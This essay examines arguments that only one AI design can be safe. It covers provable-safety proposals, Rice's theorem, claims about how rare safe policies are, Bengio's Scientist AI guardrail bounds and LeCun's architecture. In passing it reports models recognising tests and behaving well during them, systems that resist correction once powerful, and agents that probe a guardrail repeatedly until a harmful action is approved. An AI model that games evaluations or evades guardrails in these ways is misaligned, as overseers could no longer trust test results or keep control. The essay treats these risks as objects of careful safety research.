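He therefore recasts Dawid's three arguments as reasons for pursuit. If only one theory offers any hope of solving a problem, it is sensible to keep working on it, and one or two rivals would hardly change that. The success of similar theories provides a promising analogy. Unexpected explanations matter because scientists want theories that explain a lot, even though a theory that says more is less likely to be right. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, cannot be more probable than the laws of Kepler and Galileo that follow from it, but physicists value it more. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, uses Sakurai's theory of the strong force to criticize Dawid in a similar way.

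Dawid rejects this reading of his arguments. According to Cabrera, he said at a 2015 workshop in Munich that the arguments are reasons to believe. He also thinks that purely practical considerations rarely settle what to work on, because they conflict. For example, finishing an existing theory may be efficient, but starting afresh may free people from worn-out ideas. Such considerations should decide the choice only if all the theories are about equally promising.

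Cabrera replies that a theory's probability cannot settle whether it is worth pursuing either, since cost, feasibility and ethics also matter. This seems right. A project with a 0.05 chance of a result worth 100 has an expected value of 5, more than the 2 expected from a project with a 0.5 chance of a result worth 4. But the chance of success still affects the expected value, so Dawid is right that evidence about viability bears on what to pursue. Cabrera admits that philosophers have no widely accepted account of when a theory is worth pursuing. *Rationally warranted promise* proposes one, but it is explicitly programmatic and leaves detailed case studies for later.

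Treating uniqueness arguments as reasons to pursue a theory rather than believe it answers Ellis and Silk, and most of what Rovelli says, because nobody has to claim that an untested theory is established. But it makes Oriti's objection more pressing, because he is worried about where researchers put their effort. If the lack of alternatives is a reason to work on the leading theory, it draws more researchers to the theory where most of them already work.

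It could equally be a reason to do the opposite, because an additional search is especially valuable when few people have looked. In the example with independent groups, if there are nine rivals, the first group to look has a 0.1 chance of finding one. An eleventh group has only a 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035 chance of finding one that the first ten missed.

### Evidence about jobs and funding

Part of Oriti's charge is that believing a theory has no alternatives leads physicists to put less effort into finding them. If he is right, the effect should be visible in hiring, grants and publications.

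The critics offer very little evidence of this kind. Dawid himself wrote in 2013 that string theorists formed one of the largest communities in theoretical physics and had for many years produced most of the field's top-cited papers. This shows that string theory received much attention, but physicists may have found it more fruitful than its rivals. Smolin attributes its popularity to groupthink and career incentives. Ellis and Silk suggest that journals should move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that physicists should rethink its domination of some departments, but they give no figures for that domination.

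Oriti says that he relies mostly on the literature and personal experience. He cites Kyle Stanford's argument that professional careers, peer review and very large projects have made science more conservative. He also cites research by Aaron Clauset and colleagues on academic hiring, which found that a small share of universities trains most professors. But Clauset and his colleagues studied computer science, business and history, and did not examine whether a belief that a theory had no rivals affected who was hired.

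To support the charge, someone would have to count the physicists who worked on each approach to quantum gravity over several decades and find out what reasons hiring committees and funders gave for their decisions. The history of string theory offers a rough test. Dawid reports that string theorists were very confident in the 1990s and have since become more cautious in public. If confidence had been keeping people away from rival approaches, work on those approaches should have grown as confidence declined. The comparison would have to allow for other causes, such as the collider's failure to find supersymmetric particles.

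Dawid's side also needs such a count. His argument from a failed search depends on how many people looked for rivals and how likely they were to find them, so it has little evidence behind it when nearly everyone in the field worked on the leading theory. He has given scientists a reason to support alternatives, but he has not shown that those who accept his arguments do so.

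## Claims that only one AI architecture can be safe

Some failures of a very powerful AI system, such as a permanent loss of control, could be impossible to undo. Its developers may therefore not be able to wait for data to find out whether they are wrong, as string theorists can. For this reason, some researchers want a theoretical case for safety before anyone runs such a system, and a few argue that such a case is possible for only one kind of design.

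### What tests can show about an AI system

Evaluators typically test a model by asking it questions and examining its answers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), which sets out a British government research programme, points out that the set of questions is finite and that the evaluator sees only a random sample of answers. It concludes that nobody can rely on current safety techniques, even in combination, to ensure safety.

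If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, its developers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. This is because a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every test, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.0003. To rule out rates above one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a failure. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, expects society to demand roughly that standard of high-impact systems, and calculates that at that rate a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days.

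Tests on today's models may also reveal little about more capable ones, which could have options that weaker models lack. Models can sometimes detect tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that some models produced explicit reasoning about whether they were being tested.

Such awareness makes a good test result less informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that her tests would reveal the flaw with probability 0.8. If they reveal nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

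(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

If the model can recognise most of her tests and behave well in them, the tests might have only a 0.2 chance of revealing the flaw. The same clean result then leaves the probability that the model has the flaw at 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

### Reasoning without direct tests

Scientists usually test a theory's predictions, and engineers test a design and fix its failures. Neither method applies directly to AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Experiments on current models still provide evidence, but someone has to argue that the results carry over to those systems. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, therefore also borrow methods from other fields, including theoretical computer science.

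Computer scientists do not know whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, but they have proved that certain techniques cannot settle the question. If the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so we cannot conclude that an AI will share human values merely because it is very capable. Like those proofs, the thesis would rule out one kind of argument without settling the question, since it does not show that AI systems will have bad goals or that some other design would have good ones.

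Some critics argue that theories of AI risk are themselves untestable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on these grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The critics, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they say a theory of how training works should also predict something about earlier systems, and that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

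One reader of the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that logical reasoning is still a legitimate reason for concern. This is true, but the reasoning needs premises, such as claims about what goals training produces, and researchers can at least begin to examine those claims in existing models.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humanity gets only one try, because developers can correct an AI only until it is able to defeat everyone, and every safety measure must work by then. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, in which developers can find and fix problems as they did with cars and planes. That is a good reply if the failures at those stages are visible and recoverable, but it does not address a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. If such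 a system is likely, a proof of safety would be extremely valuable, but that is no reason to think that any design has such a proof.

### Provably safe systems as the only path

The most explicit uniqueness argument is in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a formal proof that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what the software must and must not do. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety.

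The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in one widely used formal system. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write both the software and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the resulting software would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify.

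Their candidate class is every way of controlling AGI, and the constraint is that control must hold even against a superintelligent adversary. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one would exploit it.
3. Evidence short of proof is not enough, because an adversary can manipulate evidence and beliefs.
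4. Therefore, only systems with explicit, checked proofs can guarantee safety.

The argument for the first premise relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every situation that fits those axioms. For an isolated computer that the axioms describe fully, the premise is correct, since the computer has finitely many states and going through them all would be a proof. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to write. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system may therefore have no flaw for an adversary to exploit, even if nobody has managed to prove that.

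Safety also depends on things outside the computer, which the axioms may describe only partly. Suppose the engineer at the chemical plant leaves the maximum pressure of the gas supply out of her axioms. She can't prove that her controller prevents explosions, because it would fail at some enormous pressure. If the real supply never comes close to that pressure, the controller is safe anyway. A missing proof shows only that a failure is possible in some situation the axioms allow, and that situation may never occur.

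The third premise is too strong. The evaluator's clean test result lowered her probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.17, contrary to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence". Manipulation weakens such evidence but does not always make it worthless. Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to the authorities that a drug is safe. Drug regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring strong evidence more than requiring mathematical proof.

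If "guarantee" means "proof", the conclusion is true by definition and doesn't rule out that systems without a proof are safe. The body of the paper makes weaker claims than its subtitle. It describes the approach as "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and says it "may be" the only guaranteed solution to the control problem.

### What a proof of safety would still need

A proof that a program meets its specification would be a much better reason to trust it than having ruled out its rivals. But Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that several components of their plan do not exist. Someone has to discover the algorithms, write the specification, produce code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. They consider the last two steps the hardest, and hope that AI will soon do them quickly.

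There is some evidence for this hope. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 27 per cent of a set of programming problems in the language Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, and 82 per cent in Dafny. The success rate on pure verification in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These rates have probably improved since. However, writing a correct program for a well-specified problem is much easier than turning everything a large neural network has learned into verified code.

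Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to turn an AI's knowledge into code. The AI might write down what it knows as a program, or other AI tools might extract the knowledge from its network. They worry that the first may require an AI already at the level of AGI, which could be too late. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can go into code grows with intelligence. His examples are cats, which can't code, and people, who can express a modest fraction of what they know. Two species are weak evidence, but researchers could test the conjecture by measuring the share in successive models.

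A proof about hardware covers only what the mathematical description includes. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually gives the attacker a way in. A proof about the chip's logical design would not cover the capacitor.

The specification could be the hardest part. It is fairly easy to state formally that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials, but much harder to state that an AI must do no harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. He treats what is really harmful as a random variable O and the specification as a variable I, and derives

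I(O; I) < H(O).

H(O) measures the uncertainty about what is harmful, and I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Under the inequality, some uncertainty always remains. The standard theorem he cites allows the two sides to be equal, so his claim that they are never equal depends on his assumption that harm is ambiguous and external to the specification.

Even if Young is right, an incomplete specification can prevent harm by being too cautious. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, so that H(O) = 1 bit, and a rule forbids every harmful action along with half of the harmless ones. It forbids three quarters of all actions, and two thirds of those are harmful. The rule therefore supplies only about 0.31 bits of information about harm, yet it permits no harmful action. For robots, Young similarly favours physical limits on speed, force and reach that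 hold whatever the software does. It is much less clear whether anyone could write a sufficiently cautious rule for an AI that gives advice or runs a company, and still find the AI useful.

### Rice's theorem and safety by architecture

Other arguments for particular architectures start from limits on what any computer can verify. Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

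No procedure can always detect whether a program will never print the word LAUNCH. Given any program M and input i, one could write a second program that runs M on i with its output hidden and then prints LAUNCH. This second program prints LAUNCH exactly when M stops on i, so a procedure that could always detect the property could also determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

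Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print LAUNCH. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An engineer who rejects every program with that answer will throw away some safe programs, but she will not run an unsafe one if the checker's other answers are correct. Finally, the theorem does not concern probability, so tests can still increase our confidence that an unproved program is safe.

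In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume that a judge function already exists, which determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Their candidates are all AI models that a computer could run. They infer from the theorem that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model always satisfies the judge function. They add that developers can build infinitely many models that do satisfy it by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They conclude that developers should use an architecture that guarantees alignment, rather than impose alignment afterwards on an arbitrary model.

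Both premises are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. As Melo and colleagues stress, Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for arbitrary models. A developer only needs to know about the model she has trained, and the theorem does not rule out proving something about that model or collecting good evidence.

Their own solution does not require a particular architecture either. If a model is certain to stop, its developers can run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a dummy output that it accepts. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, however the model works inside. Developers could add this filter to an existing language model, which looks very much like imposing alignment after training.

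The model must stop because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. This requirement matters more for agents, which run a model repeatedly in a loop. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They accept that this makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it, because a system can do something terrible and then stop. Deciding whether a system is aligned may also be impractical. One can in principle check a network on all 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit inputs, but at a billion a second this would take about 40 trillion years.

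The filter avoids that computation by shifting the difficulty to the judge. It also assumes that an acceptable output always exists. If the reactor in the chemical plant is overheating, doing nothing may be the controller's worst option.

General limits on alignment can coexist with useful results about narrower goals. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers. One proves lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment, even under favourable conditions. The other treats corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a goal that remains tractable despite those limits.

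### One architecture from one postulate

Daniil Strizhov claims a stronger uniqueness result than Melo and colleagues do. In the abstract of his framework, he starts from a single postulate, that a finite structure exists, and claims to prove that any system that certifies solutions over finite structures must converge to one architecture. That architecture has a fixed space, a decidable test and append-only memory, in which the system can add records but never change old ones. The claim therefore covers systems that certify solutions, not AI systems in general. Strizhov formalised the framework for finite binary trees, a simple kind of branching structure, and implemented it in two programming languages, in one case to solve visual puzzles.

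The postulate alone can't support this conclusion. It doesn't mention certification or memory, so the argument must depend mostly on how those terms are defined. For example, a program that checks completed sudoku grids certifies solutions over a finite structure, and it can delete each grid before checking the next. Either an empty memory counts as append-only, in which case the append-only requirement excludes very little, or the definition of certification already requires a record.

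A system could also certify answers correctly and still be unsafe. For example, it could correctly certify that a molecule meets a poisoner's requirements, and a perfect record of the calculation would not prevent the poisoning. The result might help build reliable solvers, but it gives no reason to think that an AI with this architecture would do no harm.

### Do safe policies have measure zero?

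Yao tries to exclude far more designs. He claims that alignment by machine learning is logically impossible, which would leave three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept the risk, or find new designs that are safe by construction. One of his main arguments is that only a vanishingly small fraction of the policies, or patterns of behaviour, that a network could have are safe.

His first theorem is that the parameter settings that give robustly safe policies in ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A line on a page, for example, has measure zero because it has no area. Someone who picked settings at random would then have no chance of picking a safe one.

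Yao's proof seems to be wrong. He defines a policy's safety margin as the smallest distance from any input to a boundary where the network's decision changes, and counts the policy as safe if its margin is at least ε. He argues that arbitrarily small changes to a safy policy's parameters can push the margin below ε. But he also says that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, which implies that a policy whose margin exceeds ε stays safe under all sufficiently small changes. Suppose ε is 1, a policy has a margin of 1.5, and the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the parameters. Every policy within a distance of 0.25 then has a margin of at least 1, so the safe policies fill a region with positive volume.

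Finding an unsafe policy in every small region would not show that safe policies are rare. Every interval of the number line contains fractions, yet the fractions have measure zero, meaning they make up none of the interval's length.

Yao's own simulation also fits badly with the theorem. He sampled 50,000 simple linear policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below his threshold of 0.01. This threshold is looser than robust safety, so the simulation does not directly refute the theorem. But he presents it as support, even though random sampling in it finds an acceptable policy about once in every 270 tries.

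Another of Yao's theorems reaches a tiny fraction of safe policies by assuming that only one policy is safe. Four binary inputs have 16 possible patterns, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies that assign a yes or no answer to every pattern, so one safe policy would be 1 in 65,536. But if a wrong answer is dangerous for only two of the 16 patterns, the other 14 answers can be anything, so 2¹⁴ of the 2¹⁶ policies are safe, which is one in four.

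### What training finds

Even a correct proof that safe policies are rare would not show that training misses them. The chance that training produces a safe policy is

P(safe) = Σ P(training produces π),

where the sum runs over the safe policies π. Counting policies gives the right answer only if training is equally likely to produce each of them, and developers use training precisely because it is not. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and far fewer than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ of them get 99 per cent right. Trained networks do this routinely.

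Training can also reach a set of measure zero, or get close enough for practical purposes. Suppose that the only ideal value of a parameter is 3, and that each training step halves the distance to it. Starting from 11, the parameter is within 0.01 of the ideal value after ten steps, although a random choice would almost certainly miss 3. Yao argues that a typical training path misses the safe policies altogether, but he assumes as an axiom that the set of safe policies is too thin for such a path to meet. Even if his measure-zero theorem were correct, it would not prove this axiom, because a path can easily cross a set with no volume, such as a surface in ordinary space.

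The digits example does not show that training finds safe policies. Developers can check the network's answers on pictures that were not in its training data, but they may be unable to create the situations in which a powerful AI's behaviour matters most. Many policies could behave equally well in training but differ in those situations. Developers need evidence about training itself to estimate which of these policies it is more likely to produce.

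Arguments about the goals of AI systems have the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most possible goals that would make an AI act friendly lead to disaster once the AI pursues them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office are also not generous, yet nobody suspects a colleague of poisoning the cookies without specific evidence. They are right that counting motives is not enough. But people know from long experience why colleagues bring cookies, and have much less experience of what drives a new kind of AI.

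Yao argues separately that checking a policy is intractable. He proves that a fast method for verifying every policy would also quickly solve a class of logical problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. He focuses on the worst case because, he says, a capable AI will seek out the rare inputs on which safety fails. That is a good reason to consider the worst inputs, but his theorem also covers the worst policies, and developers can choose policies that are easier to check.

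The rarity of safe policies does not by itself make a design hopeless, because engineers do not choose programs at random. Programs with a proof of safety are also a tiny share of all possible programs, so an argument from rarity alone would count against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal too.

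## Claims that an AI is safe because of how it is built

Other researchers claim only that their own design is safe, not that every other design fails, so their claims avoid many of the problems with the arguments of Yao and of Tegmark and Omohundro. They call an AI system safe by design if its safety is supposed to follow from its construction or training objective rather than from tests of its behaviour. Such a claim still needs premises to get from the design to a safe outcome, and it matters which of these its supporters have proved, which they have measured and which they assume.

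### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build what he calls Scientist AI. He thinks the main danger in current systems comes from goals that nobody chose. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and developers then reward it for answers that evaluators like. Either step could teach it to steer people rather than inform them.

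In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares his alternative to the laws of physics, which let us predict what will happen but have no preference about it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

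Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the detailed safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, software would first rewrite every record in the training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a claim that someone made. For example, the false statement that the sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. Bengio and colleagues list what this software must do but have not supplied an algorithm.

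The predictor Q then learns to estimate the probability of a statement y in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the data and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, intended to be broad and neutral. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might account for the data. Whenever someone has claimed x, one of the proposed causes must be that x is true, so the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is right as well as whether a person would make it.

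The training objective J measures how far a predictor is from the posterior, and must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The posterior is therefore the only perfect predictor by this measure. This is a uniqueness claim, but the designers impose it as a requirement on J. It holds only for a given prior and data, so a different prior would give a different target.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the range of models it considers, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

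### Disinterest as a symmetry

To make the predictor disinterested, the developers can penalise it for predicting the future badly but must not penalise it for causing a future they dislike. The objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of deploying the predictor. Current methods that reward a model for pleasing its users would break this rule.

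Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. Let σ be any shuffle of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ,

and a training process is consequence-invariant if it treats Q and its shuffled version alike. They prove that the posterior has this property. The proof is short, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the past data, and the shuffle changes neither.

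Their main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line, and is more likely to move in whichever direction the predictor's published forecast favours. Let b(z) be the amount by which the predicted probability of a step to the right exceeds one half when the marker is at z. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

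The equation rules out a predictor that steers the marker to +5 from every starting position, because it would have to push right at both 2 and −2. But the equation allows a predictor that keeps the marker at 0 by pushing left at 2 and right at −2.

Bengio and colleagues point out this gap themselves. The symmetry protects against steering towards an outcome only if another outcome is its equal counterpart under the prior, and an AI escaping human control has no obvious counterpart. The symmetry is only one part of their safety argument, and its role is to ensure that training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors.

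### The bound on dangerous predictors

Real training never quite reaches the posterior, so the predictor might be dangerous at some point during training. Bengio and colleagues therefore place it behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event H, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is at least α, the system withholds the answer. (The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.) A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would, over the whole deployment, raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers choose.

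The main theorem sorts all possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of J. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when networks are initialised at random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C times its value at initialisation, and hence at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, so it is also at most C × R.

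If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is 10¹², the bound is 1 and gives no assurance. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Including C still improves on Yao's argument, because Yao counts policies without showing which ones training finds.

### Is coordinated deception rare?

The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many wrong judgements that all support the same plan. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good, and a player has to find a good move 100 times, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

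The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose 100 users would be seriously harmed only if the guardrail missed the danger in 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 misses in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The number is this tiny almost entirely because of independence, which Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not assume. Neural networks use the same internal features to answer similar questions, so one flaw can cause many mistakes. If one predictor in a million in some band has a flaw that makes it underrate psychological harm in every conversation, R is at least 10⁻⁶. That is still small, but the bound becomes useless if training favours such predictors by a factor of only a million.

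An appendix gives a more careful version. Treat a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question it might answer, of which m matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the share of the error that falls in the harmful dimensions averages m/d. The chance that this share reaches some larger value v is at most

exp[−(d/2) × (v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], where b = m/d.

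With d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.1, the chance is below 10⁻³¹³. But if the network's errors naturally fall in the harmful dimensions ten times as often, the typical share is 0.1 and such a predictor isn't rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their exponent can collapse in this way. Their full bound also has terms for uneven initialisation, for the number of harmful patterns, and for anything visible to the training process that happens to correlate with danger. They expect these terms to grow with m and not with d, but they haven't proved it.

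A harder problem is that the theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare in every band, including those with very low loss. A randomly initialised network plausibly has no plan, but nearly all such networks also predict badly. The low-loss bands contain only the random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. These are so improbable that nobody will ever draw one by chance, so we can't learn how many of them are dangerous by looking at ordinary random networks.

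The argument for a small C is that training does not reward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This seems reasonable if the developers follow the rules, but such accidents may not be rare. For instance, if the data contain few examples of subtle manipulation, many accurate predictors could underrate it in the same way. The design requires a minimum share of training to cover safety questions, which should help with the kinds of harm the designers anticipated.

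The chain from design to safety looks like this:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The rewritten data separate facts from claims | Assumed |
| The posterior is the only minimum of the objective | Required of the design |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The training process is consequence-invariant | Required, but hard to check from outside |
| With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
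| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Assumed, with a geometric argument |
| Training does not favour them much | Assumed |
| If the last two premises hold, a dangerous predictor is unlikely | Proved |
| The posterior recognises the relevant hazards | Assumed |
| The guardrail would be safe if it used the posterior | Assumed |

Nobody has measured any of these. Someone who rejects the two premises about dangerous predictors can still rely on a simpler result. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the guardrail is safe when it uses the posterior, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't show that the system is safe at any particular stage of training.

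### Hazards the posterior misses and agents built on top

The theorem defines danger by the posterior's probability of harm, which may be low even when harm will occur. Suppose that two chemicals in the engineer's plant react violently, but nobody has recorded the reaction and the data contain no evidence that it would happen. The posterior then gives an explosion a low probability, and a predictor that matches the posterior counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from their argument, along with deliberate misuse.

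The guardrail also judges answers one at a time. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, the log-odds rise by 10 in total, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 per cent, although no single answer looked risky. Whoever deploys the system therefore needs a separate argument that the whole sequence of answers is safe.

Predictions that affect their own subject are a further difficulty. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may make it fail. LawZero would address this by asking the predictor what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and by keeping the consequences of that answer out of training. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem.

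The most important limit is that the argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, as Bengio and colleagues say themselves. A programmer can turn any good predictor into an agent by writing a loop that uses it to estimate which of 1,000 actions is most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that keeping the predictor out of such a loop is "a governance commitment", not something the design enforces. It also quotes LawZero as admitting that developers can easily give the system goals, but in Fornasiere and colleagues' overview those words describe ordinary language models. The objection is still sound, because such a loop would work with any accurate predictor.

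Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the first use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail for existing agents, and that the next step would be to design an agent on the same principles. Even the first use changes the problem. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 different harmful actions, with independent chances of approval, will get at least one past it with probability

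1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The theorem is about a predictor that would have to coordinate its own mistakes, whereas here the agent finds mistakes the predictor made by accident. Bengio recognises the danger and says the agents will also need to be designed not to exploit the guardrail.

### Tests that Scientist AI still needs

The 2026 paper proposes several experiments but reports none. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. Finding none would not establish the claim, because a thousand runs without a dangerous predictor would rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is far higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Researchers could also check whether anything visible during training, such as gradient size, predicts which of two equally accurate predictors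 is more dangerous. If it does, C may be large.

Experiments to measure how rare dangerous networks are among random ones would have to train the networks from scratch. Bengio and colleagues do not want to build the predictor from an existing language model, which may already have absorbed human goals. Fine-tuning such a model could show whether the method improves honesty, but would provide little evidence about how rare dangerous networks are.

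Other tests can check whether hidden variables keep their meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that this meaning could drift, so that "this is harmful" no longer means what people mean by it. Researchers can look for drift by checking whether the predictor answers a question the same way when it is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x".

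*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models already have one kind of consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event y must equal the average of its chances with and without some hidden cause z:

P(y) = P(y | z)P(z) + P(y | not z)P(not z).

Suppose a model gives z a probability of 0.5, and gives y a probability of 0.8 if z is true and 0.2 if it isn't. The model should then give y a probability of 0.5, so a direct answer of 0.3 would be inconsistent. Earlier studies cited in *Latent Coherence* found that language models also break simpler rules, such as the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

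Consistency is necessary for honesty about probabilities, but not sufficient. A predictor that always reported half the correct probability of harm would pass this test, because halving both conditional probabilities also halves the total. Finding the error would require comparing its forecasts with what happened.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun wants AI systems to have goals, but only goals that people give them, and within limits that the systems can't change. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that works in a loop:

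1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A learned world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states, and the planner searches for the sequence with the lowest cost.
5. The system carries out the first action and plans again.

The designers fix part of the cost function, and training can't change it. LeCun later distinguished the task from the guardrails. In 2025 he described his proposal as hardwiring a system so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. These could range from submission to humans to simple rules such as not running anyone over.

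If f is the world model, the planner solves this problem:

minimise the task cost of the predicted states, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

subject to gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every time t.

The claim of safety by construction is partly right. If the search works, the chosen plan satisfies every guardrail in the predicted future. A user can't persuade the system to ignore a guardrail, as people sometimes persuade a language model to act against its training, because the guardrail is part of the calculation that selects each action.

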